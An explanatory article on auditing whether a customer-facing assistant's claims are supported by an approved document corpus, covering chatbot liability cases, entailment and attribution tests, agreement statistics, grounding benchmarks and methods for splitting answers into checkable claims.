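# Checking that an assistant's claims follow from an approved set of documents

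## What it means for an answer to follow from approved documents

Many organisations run a conversational assistant that may answer only from documents they have approved, such as an insurer's policy terms or a hospital's patient leaflets. Those documents, fixed at a given version, are the approved corpus. Checking the assistant means deciding whether what it told a user follows from the corpus. People who try this soon disagree about what "follows" should mean.

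*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows what can happen when a chatbot's answer contradicts the page it links to. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto at the reduced bereavement fare. A chatbot there told him that passengers who needed to fly immediately, or who had "already travelled", could submit their ticket for the reduced rate within 90 days of its issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within the week, but Air Canada refused to pay. The chatbot's reply had linked to the airline's own page on bereavement fares, which ruled out requests made after the trip.

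Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, and that it was not liable for information from a chatbot. The tribunal rejected both arguments, holding that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it appears on an ordinary page or in a chatbot's reply. It also said the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its statements accurate and not misleading. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

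Anyone who compared the reply with the page it linked to would have seen that the two conflicted, even without knowing anything about airline fares. Including the link did not prevent the error.

Air Canada's chatbot had contradicted a page, but in a later German case a clinic's chatbot made a claim that the clinic's website did not support. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the cosmetic surgery clinic to stop presenting its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) explains that the chatbot had given the two doctors that title and others, none of which they held. Nothing on the clinic's website called them specialists. The clinic argued that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own texts, which contained no false statement on the point, but the court still held the clinic responsible.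 The judgment was not final as of June 2026, according to a case note by the law firm CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

### Entailment and its three labels

Natural language inference, the branch of language processing that studies when one text follows from another, has labels for this difference. It compares a premise, here a passage from the corpus, with a claim, which is one statement in an answer that the documents could support or contradict. The premise *entails* the claim if a careful reader who accepts the premise would have to accept the claim. It *contradicts* the claim if it implies that the claim is false. The third label, usually called "neutral" but more plainly "neither", covers everything else.

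Air Canada's bereavement policy does not apply to requests made after travel. This rule entails that a passenger who has already flown home cannot claim the reduced fare for that trip. It contradicts the chatbot's claim that such a passenger has 90 days to apply. The claim that the reduced fare was about $380 each way gets the label "neither" because the rule does not cover prices.

An assistant that may state only what its corpus supports fails in both of the last two cases, so both count as "unsupported". Distinguishing them still matters because they require different evidence. An auditor (a person who judges support by reading the answer and the documents) can prove a contradiction by pointing to one sentence, but establishing "neither" takes much more work because the auditor has to be confident that no passage in the corpus supports the claim.

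"Would have to accept" is a looser standard than logical proof, because careful readers add up numbers, work out dates and know what ordinary words mean. The organisation has to decide in advance how much of this to allow, and what grades of support, if any, to use between yes and no.

### The "according to" test

Few auditors have a background in logic or linguistics, so they need a question they can ask themselves. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues provide one in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021): can you put "according to the documents" in front of a sentence in the answer and still affirm it?

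In their formal definition, *P* is a set of passages from a corpus, *s* is a sentence that makes sense without any conversation around it, and *t* is the time at which the system produces *s*. Then *s* at time *t* is attributable to *P* if and only if a generic hearer would affirm, "with a chosen level of confidence", the statement "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* as of time *t*.

The time matters because the same source can support a claim on one date and not on another. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and true in 2021, though the source, which dates the musician's death to 29 November 2001, had not changed. An assistant that tells a customer "you have nine days left" is also making a claim that depends on the date.

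The requirement that *s* stand alone is harder to meet, because replies in a conversation rarely do. In the running example of Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out, and the system replies that he was 25. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked against a document without knowing who "he" is and when he was that age. The full definition therefore replaces the sentence with a paraphrase that means the same thing without any context: "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released." A sentence with no clear paraphrase fails, whatever the source contains. The Harrison paraphrase passes even though the source doesn't state his age, because the hearer can calculate it from his birth date in February 1943 and the album's release date in November 1968.

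The test therefore allows inference, which causes difficulty when an inference depends on knowledge outside the source. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. A "generic hearer" is an idealisation, and real people have different background knowledge.

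Rashkin and colleagues address this by telling annotators to apply the test strictly and assume nothing beyond what the text conveys. Readers still disagreed. For example, one reply stated that John Mayer had created a charitable fund, but the sentence in the source passage about the fund's creation gave only the surname. The trained annotators accepted the reply. Two of the researchers, who rated a small set of examples as experts, did not, because the passage left some doubt about which Mayer it meant. Most disagreements between the two groups came from this kind of vagueness, and the experts were usually stricter.

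The annotators' instructions also go beyond entailment. A reply counts as "not fully attributable" if its wording misleads, if it lacks important context, or if it changes even slight details. An operator would want to catch all of these problems, but they need different repairs, and a single "no" does not identify which one occurred. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that some uses need finer measures than their yes/no question. There is a good case for first asking whether the documents entail each claim, then separately asking what the answer suggests or leaves out.

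In one experiment, annotators rated replies from T5, a Google language model, after it was trained on conversational question answering. When the model had the source document in its input, the annotators judged about 87 percent of its intelligible replies attributable to the document. When it had only the conversation, the figure fell to between 22 and 25 percent, depending on the model's size. This gap suggests that the test detects what it should. Still, the replies that passed in the second case followed from a document the model had not been given. "Follows from" describes a relation between two texts, so a passing verdict does not establish that the assistant used the document.

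### Support and truth

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is factual. They take the source as given and leave its quality to a separate evaluation. A statement can therefore be false even though the source supports it, or true without that support.

Suppose Air Canada's chatbot had quoted the reduced fare of about $380 when its only source was the rule on late requests. The tribunal accepted that figure, which an airline employee had given Moffatt by telephone, so the claim would have been true as far as anyone in the case could tell, but unsupported. Now suppose an airline relaxes its rule on a Monday but doesn't correct its web page until Friday. Until then, when its chatbot tells customers that they cannot apply after travelling, the claim is supported by the page but false.

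Even people often write text that is true but not supported by its source. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators compare news articles with the highlights that journalists had written for them, and the annotators judged only 54 percent of the intelligible highlights to be supported. Many of the others were probably still true, since the journalists are unlikely to have gotten nearly half of their own stories wrong.

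Checking whether approved documents support an answer is useful even though customers care about truth, mainly because support is a question somebody can settle. The documents are finite and have owners, and two auditors who disagree can go back to the same page. If a supported answer is false, the organisation can correct the document. But the check doesn't protect the organisation from errors in the documents themselves, and on the tribunal's reasoning a company is as legally responsible for its static pages as for its chatbot.

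### Scoring a checker

Whoever does the checking will make mistakes, and so will any verifier, meaning a program or model that takes a claim and source text and returns a verdict on support. Suppose that an auditor has gone through 100 claims and found 20 unsupported. A verifier then judges the same claims, with these results:

| | Auditor: unsupported | Auditor: supported |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier flags the claim | 15 | 8 |
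| Verifier passes the claim | 5 | 72 |

The *detection rate* is the share of real faults that the checker flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that it flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10 percent. Both rates are needed to judge a checker, because a checker that flags everything detects every fault but also flags every sound item.

Both rates treat the auditor as right. When two auditors rate the same claims, neither has that status, and the natural question is how far they agree. Raw agreement flatters them. In the table the two raters agree on 15 + 72 = 87 claims out of 100, but a verifier that passed everything without reading it would still agree with the auditor on 80. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

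kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each flagged claims at its own rate, independently of the other. The auditor flags 20 percent of claims and the verifier 23 percent. By chance, they would both flag 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046 of the claims and both pass 0.80 × 0.77 = 0.616, for a total agreement of 0.662. The observed agreement is 0.87, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662), or about 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is what the verifier that passes everything scores.

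Correcting for chance agreement matters with real data. Rashkin and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure on which 0 and 1 have the same meanings. On whether a source supported a reply or summary, their annotators reached alphas between 0.69 and 0.79 across four datasets. Alphas between annotators and experts were lower, at 0.54 for conversational replies and 0.61 for news summaries. On the preliminary question of whether a news summary was intelligible, annotators and experts gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, but the alpha was close to zero, meaning they agreed about as often as expected by chance.

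Kappa is also flawed because it depends on how common faults are. If the same verifier, with a 75 percent detection rate and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, checks 1,000 claims of which only 20 are unsupported, it catches 15 faults and raises 98 false alarms. Raw agreement rises to about 90 percent, but kappa drops from 0.62 to 0.20 even though the verifier is no worse than before. It is therefore not fair to compare kappas from test sets with different shares of faults.

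### An insurer's assistant

Consider an invented travel insurer whose approved corpus consists of five statements:

- (A) Lost baggage is covered up to €1,200 per passenger.
- (B) Within that limit, electronics are covered up to €300 in total.
- (C) Most claims are decided within 10 working days.
- (D) A claim must be filed within 21 days of the flight.
- (E) Baggage returned within 14 days counts as delayed, and essentials are covered up to €150.

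A customer writes to an insurer's assistant, "The airline lost my suitcase with a €900 laptop in it. Am I covered?" The assistant answers, "Yes, lost baggage is covered up to €1,200. Claims are decided within 10 working days, and you have a month to file." The customer then asks, "And if it turns up after a week?" The assistant replies, "The same limit applies."

The assistant's two replies contain several different faults, and it takes different steps of the check to find them.

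## Fixing the documents and the rule of support

Before auditors can mark the insurer's two replies, the insurer has to tell them which text to read and how much reasoning they may use to get from the text to a claim. If these decisions aren't in writing, auditors make their own, and the error rate then depends partly on who did the checking.

### Which text counts

Companies revise their documents, so each version of the corpus needs a label, and each conversation log needs to record which version applied. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026), an IBM benchmark for assistants that combine database queries with document search, guards against unnoticed changes with a checksum, a short code computed from the names and input formats of the tools the assistant can call. If the code no longer matches the stored one, the test stops before the first question. An organisation can compute the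 same kind of code from the text of its documents.

Even with version labels, the auditor has to decide which version to use. Suppose the insurer's filing deadline was 30 days until the morning of 1 June, when the 21 days in statement (D) took effect. The assistant searches a copy of the documents that updates overnight, so that afternoon it still tells a customer "you have 30 days". The copy supports this claim, but the terms in force contradict it. The terms in force should decide the verdict, because the insurer will apply them when the customer files. The old copy is still worth keeping because it shows that the fault lay in the update. An auditor who reviews the conversation in September should also use the terms of 1 June, or later edits will change the verdict on the same answer.

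Two versions can also be in force at once. If the new deadline applies only to policies sold from 1 June, older customers keep their 30 days, and "you have 21 days" is right for only some of the people who ask. The documents then entail only the conditional claim "if you bought your policy on or after 1 June, you have 21 days".

Documents also contradict each other. If an old leaflet in the corpus still gives customers a month to file, an assistant that says "you have a month to file" is repeating an approved document. Naik and colleagues would pass the claim, because their instructions count a restatement of one passage as supported even if it contradicts another part of the document. That rule makes sense for catching a model's inventions, but it would be a bad one for an insurer, whose customer might file on day 28 and be a week too late. The insurer needs a ranking, for example policy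 terms above leaflets, newer documents above older ones, and specific provisions above general ones. Under that ranking, (D) takes precedence over the leaflet and the claim is contradicted. If the conflicting passages rank equally, the auditor should report a fault in the corpus to whoever owns the documents.

### How much reasoning to allow

Few useful answers copy the documents word for word. If a customer flew on 3 June, saying "you have until 24 June" requires arithmetic. Saying "Your laptop is covered up to €300" requires knowing that a laptop is electronics. A complete answer about the suitcase has to combine (A) and (B). "Most claims are decided within two weeks" assumes a five-day working week with no public holidays, and some auditors would hesitate to accept that assumption.

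Naik and colleagues deal with such cases by adding a middle grade. Their LLM judge, a general language model with written instructions for giving verdicts, splits a response into claims. It calls a claim grounded, their word for supported, if the claim rephrases the document or follows from it by "trivial common-sense reasoning". A claim is partially grounded if it needs less trivial common sense, and ungrounded if it doesn't follow even then. The response takes the worst grade of any of its claims. The judge can also label text "unsure" if it is so ambiguous that different readings give different verdicts. The instructions contain no example of trivial or non-trivial common sense, so the judge has to decide which is which.

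*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more lenient rule with no middle grade. To test LLM judges, its software generates pairs of conversations about the same document and plants one flaw in one turn. A verifier must then confirm that the document supports everything else. It accepts paraphrases, reasonable inferences and synthesis of several statements, "even if no single sentence states them verbatim", but rejects extrapolation and invented detail. The two-week claim would probably pass.

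The same verifier skips claims of absence unless the document directly contradicts them, on the ground that "absence is not verifiable at claim granularity". This is a sensible way to save work when filtering thousands of synthetic conversations, but an insurer shouldn't copy it, because customers act on such claims. The verifier would still catch "There is no separate limit for electronics", because (B) contradicts it, but it would give no verdict on "there is no excess to pay", because the five statements don't mention an excess. A safer rule is to require either a sentence that states the absence or a search of the whole corpus.

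The best-known three-grade scale comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe how assessors graded answers in which each sentence could cite passages from a fixed collection of about 113.5 million:

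- *Full support*: the cited passage supports all of the information in the sentence.
- *Partial support*: the passage supports some of it, and other parts lack support.
- *No support*: the passage supports no part of the sentence.

The study's instructions for the LLM judge suggest the "according to" test from the previous section. The three grades are worth 1, 0.5 and 0. If an answer has three sentences, and the first has partial support, the second has full support and the third cites nothing, its citations score (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 and its sentences score (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5. The third sentence automatically counts as unsupported, even if a passage in the collection would have supported it.

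At TREC, "partial" means that part of the sentence has no support, whereas for Naik and colleagues it means that the whole claim follows with some help from common sense. Splitting a half-supported sentence into two claims removes most of TREC's partial grades, because one claim passes and the other fails, but it doesn't help with the partial grades that Naik and colleagues use.

Human assessors who worked without seeing a model's verdict gave the middle grade, partial support, to about a quarter of 6,742 sentence-and-passage pairs, and found full support for 41 percent. The share of pairs reported as "supported" is therefore 41 percent without the partial grades or 65 percent with them. Even with the grades defined, these assessors and the LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, chose the same grade for only 56 percent of the pairs.

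To limit costs, Thakur and colleagues had assessors read only the first passage that a sentence cited, although a sentence could cite up to 20. This penalises sentences that rely on more than one passage. "Your suitcase is covered up to €1,200, but the laptop only up to €300" follows from (A) and (B) together, but an auditor who read only (A) would mark it as partially supported. The track ran again in 2025, and NIST again coordinated human assessment, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026).

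### FACTS Grounding and empty answers

An assistant can satisfy any of these rules by saying almost nothing. Asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it might reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The financial report supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain why revenue fell. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and describes a benchmark built to catch such replies. Each item contains a request, a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) and an instruction to answer only from the document. Google DeepMind (2024) gives the total as 1,719 items and calls the two phases of scoring the "Quality judge" and the "Grounding judge".

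In the quality phase, three LLM judges decide whether the response sufficiently addresses the request. A response fails only if all three find a major problem, and it then counts as inaccurate however well the document supports it. This filter is coarse by design. "It depends on your policy" would probably fail as an answer to the customer with the lost suitcase, but an answer that left out the limit on electronics might well pass. The quality phase lowered the models' scores by 1 to 5 percent and moved the top-ranked model to second place. The grounding phase then checks whether the document and the request support every claim that needs support, and a single unsupported claim makes the whole response inaccurate.

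Jacovi and colleagues used three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because models tend to favour their own output. In their results, models scored their own responses 3.23 percent higher on average. To choose the instructions for each judge, they tried seven templates on 402 responses that people had already labelled and compared them by macro-F1. This measure calculates a score combining precision and recall for grounded responses and another for ungrounded ones, then gives the two equal weight. Accuracy would have been a poor guide because most of the responses were grounded. With one template, GPT-4o matched the human label 84 percent of the time but passed 98 percent of the ungrounded responses.

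The template that worked best for two of the three judges was strict. Under it, the judge may mark a sentence as supported only on "straightforward, indisputable" evidence and may use no world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", but may join several excerpts. GPT-4o detected 68 percent of ungrounded responses with this template, against 47 percent with a similar one that didn't demand strictness. The strict template also raised GPT-4o's false alarm rate from 12 to 17 percent.

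*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the second version of the benchmark in December 2025, and this is the current version in 2026. The requests are the same, but the judges are now Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, chosen by macro-F1 on 320 human-rated responses. The table shows how well the judges of both versions did with their chosen instructions. The rates for the second version are calculated from the published precision and recall.

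| Judge | Version | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 44% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 55% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 68% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 68% | 27% |

Every judge in the table missed about a third or more of the ungrounded responses, which is a good reason to treat the leaderboard's scores as relative. The test sets differ, so the table doesn't show whether the newer judges are better.

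Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score in December 2025, at 74.2 percent, and OpenAI's o4 mini had the lowest, at 29.3 percent. The top score in the first version was 83.6 percent, but the models and judges have changed since. The four best models all come from the companies that made the two judges, but favouritism can't be the whole explanation, because the two worst models come from OpenAI, one of those companies. The results predate every model released in 2026. They also provide little evidence about deadlines and limits, because the request writers were told to avoid anything that needed mathematical or logical reasoning.

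### Recording the kind of support

All of these schemes grade how far a document supports a claim. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, propose recording what kind of support it gives. They gave four commercial systems a report on a fictional company, Acme, containing the words "total revenue reached $847.2 million", and asked for its revenue in the second quarter of 2025. One system repeated the figure, one quoted it with the words around it, and one rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million. A yes-or-no check passes all four, but the last answer relies on the assumption that the user meant total revenue.

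Sarkar and colleagues propose five possible labels: direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on added assumptions. "The cat is able to sit" is a deduction from "The cat sat on the mat". "An animal sat on the mat" depends, in their analysis, on the added assumption that a cat is an animal. "Is Acme doing well?" is harder, because any answer depends on what counts as doing well, which the report doesn't define. They want readers to see these differences because they fear that labelling a claim only as "supported" discourages people from asking how the source supports it.

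This is a workshop proposal that nobody has yet tested. Sarkar and colleagues would first list many candidate categories from earlier research, then keep those that annotators can tell apart and that matter in use, and then measure how well annotators agree. They acknowledge a serious difficulty, which is that almost any inference can be described as resting on an unstated premise, so the category for assumptions could end up covering cases meant for the others. The cat example shows the problem, since many people would say that being an animal is part of what "cat" means. They also leave open how to label a claim when the sources contradict each other.

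Without waiting for the rest of the idea, an insurer can have its auditors write down every assumption they needed to pass one of the assistant's claims. The insurer can then approve or reject an assumption such as "the customer's policy is active" once, instead of having two auditors argue about it in every conversation.

### Greetings, advice, questions and refusals

Some sentences need no support. The strict template of Jacovi and colleagues exempts greetings, opinions, questions and disclaimers, and Naik and colleagues skip greetings and self-descriptions such as "I'm a helpful assistant". Exempting a sentence by its form alone is risky. "Have you already paid the €50 excess?" is a question, but it implies that there is an excess. If the clinic's chatbot in the Hamm case had introduced the two directors as specialists in its greeting, an auditor should still have checked the title.

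Advice usually contains a claim as well. If an assistant says "File today, because your deadline is tomorrow", the documents must support the deadline. Whether they must also support the recommendation is a policy choice, and a cautious insurer could allow only advice that its documents give. Expressions of sympathy such as "That must be stressful" can go unchecked.

A refusal such as "The policy doesn't say" needs checking because it is a claim about the corpus. Naik and colleagues count it as grounded only if the information is missing. Tang and colleagues list as faults both refusing a question that the document answers and inventing an answer to one that it doesn't. An auditor has to search the whole corpus to confirm a refusal, as with other claims of absence.

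A claim fails if the corpus doesn't support it, even if it is true. For example, the assistant might add that the airline may owe compensation under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airline liability. This is correct and useful to the customer, but none of the five statements supports it. If the insurer wants its assistant to mention this, it should approve a document that includes it.

### "You are covered" under a strict and a lenient rule

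The customer with the lost suitcase asked "Am I covered?", and the assistant's reply began with "Yes". The full claim is "you are covered".

Two auditors can read the documents correctly and still reach different verdicts. A lenient auditor accepts the customer's account and assumes that somebody who writes to their insurer has a policy and will file in time. Statement (A) covers lost baggage, so this auditor marks the claim "supported". A strict auditor can't tell from the documents whether this customer has a policy, and nobody has mentioned the date of the flight, on which the deadline in (D) depends. It also isn't yet certain that the suitcase is lost, because under (E) one that comes back within 14 days counts as delayed. The strict auditor therefore marks the claim "unsupported", though not "contradicted".

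The published rules would probably split in the same way over the assistant's sentence, "Yes, lost baggage is covered up to €1,200":

| Rule | Probable verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Grounded | A reasonable inference from (A) |
| Naik and colleagues | Partially grounded | Needs assumptions about the policy and the flight |
| Thakur and colleagues, if the sentence cites (A) | Partial support | (A) gives the limit but doesn't establish this customer's entitlement |
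| Thakur and colleagues, if it cites nothing | No support | Automatic for a sentence without a citation |
| Jacovi and colleagues, strict template | Unsupported | No indisputable evidence for the "yes" |

The insurer can be strict about some inferences and lenient about others. It could let auditors do arithmetic, rely on ordinary word meanings, combine passages and accept what customers say about events, but forbid them to assume anything about a customer's policy or dates. Under these rules, "Lost baggage is covered up to €1,200" passes and "you are covered" fails. The assistant could repair the second claim by stating the conditions, as in "you are covered if your policy was active, the suitcase stays missing for more than 14 days and you file within 21 days of the flight."

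## Splitting an answer into claims that can be checked

Even with the documents and the rule of support fixed, an auditor can't give one useful verdict on "Claims are decided within 10 working days, and you have a month to file." The first half omits the word "most" from statement (C), and the second half contradicts the 21 days in (D). "The same limit applies" is even harder to check, because the auditor must first know which limit the assistant meant. Most checking systems therefore split an answer into separate claims before comparing them with the documents.

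### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the version of this method that most later work builds on. They break a response into "atomic facts", which are short statements with one piece of information each, and check every fact against a chosen source. The score of a response is

supported facts / all facts in the response

and a model's FActScore is the average of this over all the prompts it answers.

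FActScore split generated biographies of 183 people into individual facts and checked each one against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 58.3 percent of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies and 71.5 percent in those from Perplexity, which could search the web. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average, and 40 percent of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. A checker that judges whole sentences has to fail all of those mixed sentences or add a grade for partial support.

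The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source neither contradicts nor repeats itself. These assumptions roughly hold for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but not for the insurer's documents. Two careful auditors can disagree about "you are covered", and an old leaflet can contradict the policy terms. The claims also differ in importance, since a customer who believes the wrong decision time waits a few extra days, but one who believes the wrong deadline may lose the whole payment. Like the rules of support, the formula also lets a model score well by saying less. For these reasons, the list of claims is more useful to an insurer than the percentage.

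### Selecting what to check

VeriScore (2024), a successor to FActScore, extracts only verifiable claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) does this in a separate step of its method, Claimify. A language model reads each sentence and keeps it, drops it or cuts it down to its verifiable part. It should keep everything in the insurer's two replies, including the word "Yes", which is a claim that the customer is covered.

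Dropping too many claims is a worse mistake than keeping too many, because a dropped claim is never checked. An unnecessary claim takes an auditor only a few seconds.

### Resolving references

The next step is decontextualization, which means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it without the conversation. The customer had asked, "And if it turns up after a week?" Here "it" is the suitcase, and the only limit the assistant had mentioned was €1,200. The claim "The same limit applies" therefore becomes "If the suitcase turns up after a week, cover is up to €1,200." Statement (E) contradicts this, because baggage that comes back within 14 days counts as delayed, and the insurer pays only for essentials, up to €150.

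The original sentence would at least have puzzled the auditor. An incomplete rewrite, such as "The limit is €1,200", would hide the fault because it reads like a complete claim and (A) supports it.

Metropolitansky and Larson test whether a claim is missing context that would change its verdict. They write the fullest possible version of the claim, search for evidence for the short and full versions separately, and compare the verdicts. One example is "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker who finds that Smith opposes regulation in health care might wrongly reject the claim. "The court helped secure Bush's presidency" doesn't name the court, but only one court fits, so the omission shouldn't change the verdict. They applied the test to four extraction methods, using Google for the searches, and the verdicts differed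 for 11.5 to 13 percent of each method's claims.

FActScore's other successors differ in what they fill in. According to *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), SAFE replaces pronouns and phrases such as "the policy", while VeriScore keeps details of time and place. "Molecular facts" and DnDScore focus on identifying the person or thing a claim is about, and try to add as little else as possible. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the "molecular facts" method makes the language model settle every ambiguity and lets it use its own background knowledge to do so. In an insurer's check, such a model could fill a gap with a limit it learned from another company's policy.

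If readers probably wouldn't agree on one reading of a sentence, Claimify instead discards the whole sentence, even when other parts of it are clear. That suits a system that must avoid inventing claims, but an insurer should send the sentence to an auditor, since a customer couldn't tell what it meant either. Claimify's square brackets around inferred words are worth copying, because an auditor who sees "[If the suitcase turns up after a week,] cover is up to [€1,200]" knows which parts to compare with the conversation.

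The rewriter should be given the conversation but not the documents. If it were also given (E), it might interpret "the same limit" as €150 and so correct an error it was supposed to reveal.

### Dividing sentences without losing conditions

"Claims are decided within 10 working days, and you have a month to file" can be split at the "and", but other sentences can't be split without changing their meaning. "You are covered if the suitcase stays missing for more than 14 days" would become "you are covered" and "the suitcase stays missing for more than 14 days", neither of which the assistant claimed. Splitting can also lose a causal link. The documents might support both halves of "We can't pay the full €900 because electronics have their own limit" even if the second isn't the reason for the first. A comparison such as "delayed baggage pays less than lost baggage" can't be divided into smaller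 meaningful parts.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that finds the checkable part of a sentence, makes it self-contained, lists the relations within it (such as causes, comparisons, negations and attributions), and then writes claims that must preserve those relations. The model does all four steps in a single call.

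TriQua, a system by Liu and colleagues, keeps the conditions but stores them separately. Each fact has a core of subject, relation and object, to which the system can attach qualifiers. From a sentence about the population of France, TriQua extracts the core "France, has population of, 64.5 million", with one qualifier for the year 2026 and another for the exclusion of overseas departments. If the year is wrong, a verifier can mark only that qualifier as wrong. VeriScore would put all of this information into one claim, so a wrong year would make the whole claim fail.

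### Confirming that nothing was lost or added

Splitting an answer can also change its facts. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a response with a wrong statement about the actor Lanny Flaherty. If the splitter rewrites it with his correct date of birth, the claim passes and the score doesn't reflect the error. The same would happen for the insurer if the splitter changed "a month to file" to "21 days to file".

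Huang proposes three automatic measures of a split:

- *Completeness* is the probability, as estimated by an entailment model, that the claims taken together support the original text.
- *Correctness* is the share of claims that the original text supports.
- *Semantic entropy* detects repetition. The model groups claims that entail one another and calculates −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of claims in each group.

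Four distinct claims have an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. If two of the four repeat each other, the entropy falls to about 1.04. A splitter that returns the original sentence unchanged scores well on completeness and correctness but has an entropy of zero. Entropy also rises with the number of claims, so finer splits score higher whether or not anybody needs them.

Huang trained the entailment model on claims that another model had split from 180 Wikipedia summaries. It was right 99.1 percent of the time on test data made the same way, compared with 94.3 percent for the best ready-made model. On MultiNLI, a general test of entailment, it scored 72.0 percent, while three of the four ready-made models exceeded 92 percent. Using it on insurance answers would first require testing it on some.

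Metropolitansky and Larson compared complete methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. GPT-4o extracted the claims and did most of the judging. The researchers checked samples of its judgments by hand and mostly agreed with them. DnD is the splitting method used in DnDScore.

| Method | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable content captured | Uncheckable content kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
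| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

Almost all of VeriScore's claims followed from the answer, but they left out 44 percent of its checkable content. DnD left out the least, but more than one in ten of its claims didn't follow from the answer. Claimify had the best balance between faithfulness and coverage, although its developers also designed the comparison.

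People can do this check too. In *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, a manual review of 120 splits found problems in 11. Five shifted the meaning slightly, three left a sentence only partly divided, two contained an unresolved reference, and one produced an uninformative claim. Correcting them changed the scores by an average of 0.07 for those 11 splits and 0.006 across all 120. Errors at that rate hardly affect an average score, but one could still reverse the verdict on a claim about a customer's deadline.

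### The dispute over splitting

One reason to split an answer into claims is that some sentences, like those Min and colleagues counted, are only partly supported. A single label for such a sentence doesn't show which part failed, and whoever repairs the assistant needs to know that. Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026) score the citations in reports written by the system *Wyvern* claim by claim, so that they don't need a grade for partial support.

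Each additional step can introduce errors. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) note in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that some studies report better fact-checking after splitting and others report worse. According to Liu and colleagues, the typical errors that Hu, Long and Wang identify are lost context, ambiguity, excessive splitting and altered meaning.

Splitting a sentence into more claims also makes a checker more likely to reject a sound sentence, because checkers usually pass a sentence only if all of its claims pass. If a verifier wrongly flags 5 percent of sound claims and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one claim in a sound sentence split into four with probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent.

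The results of Liu and colleagues fit this. On a set of short claims supplied with evidence, their main model had an F1 score of 86.2 when it judged the claims whole, 85.9 with TriQua's splits and 83.6 with VeriScore's. With a smaller model, the gap between whole claims and TriQua's splits grew to about four points. Splitting did worse mainly because it led the models to reject more supported claims. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting each claim into two to four facts made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised verifiers, at two to four times the cost. Some verifiers also split claims internally, which leaves less to gain from splitting them beforehand.

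Results differ for longer responses. Magomere and colleagues trained a small model to split text into claims, rewarding it both for well-formed claims and for claims that a particular verifier judged correctly. They compared splitting methods by macro-F1 across six test settings, some with single sentences and others with whole responses.

| Splitting method | Average number of claims | Macro-F1 |
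|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9 |

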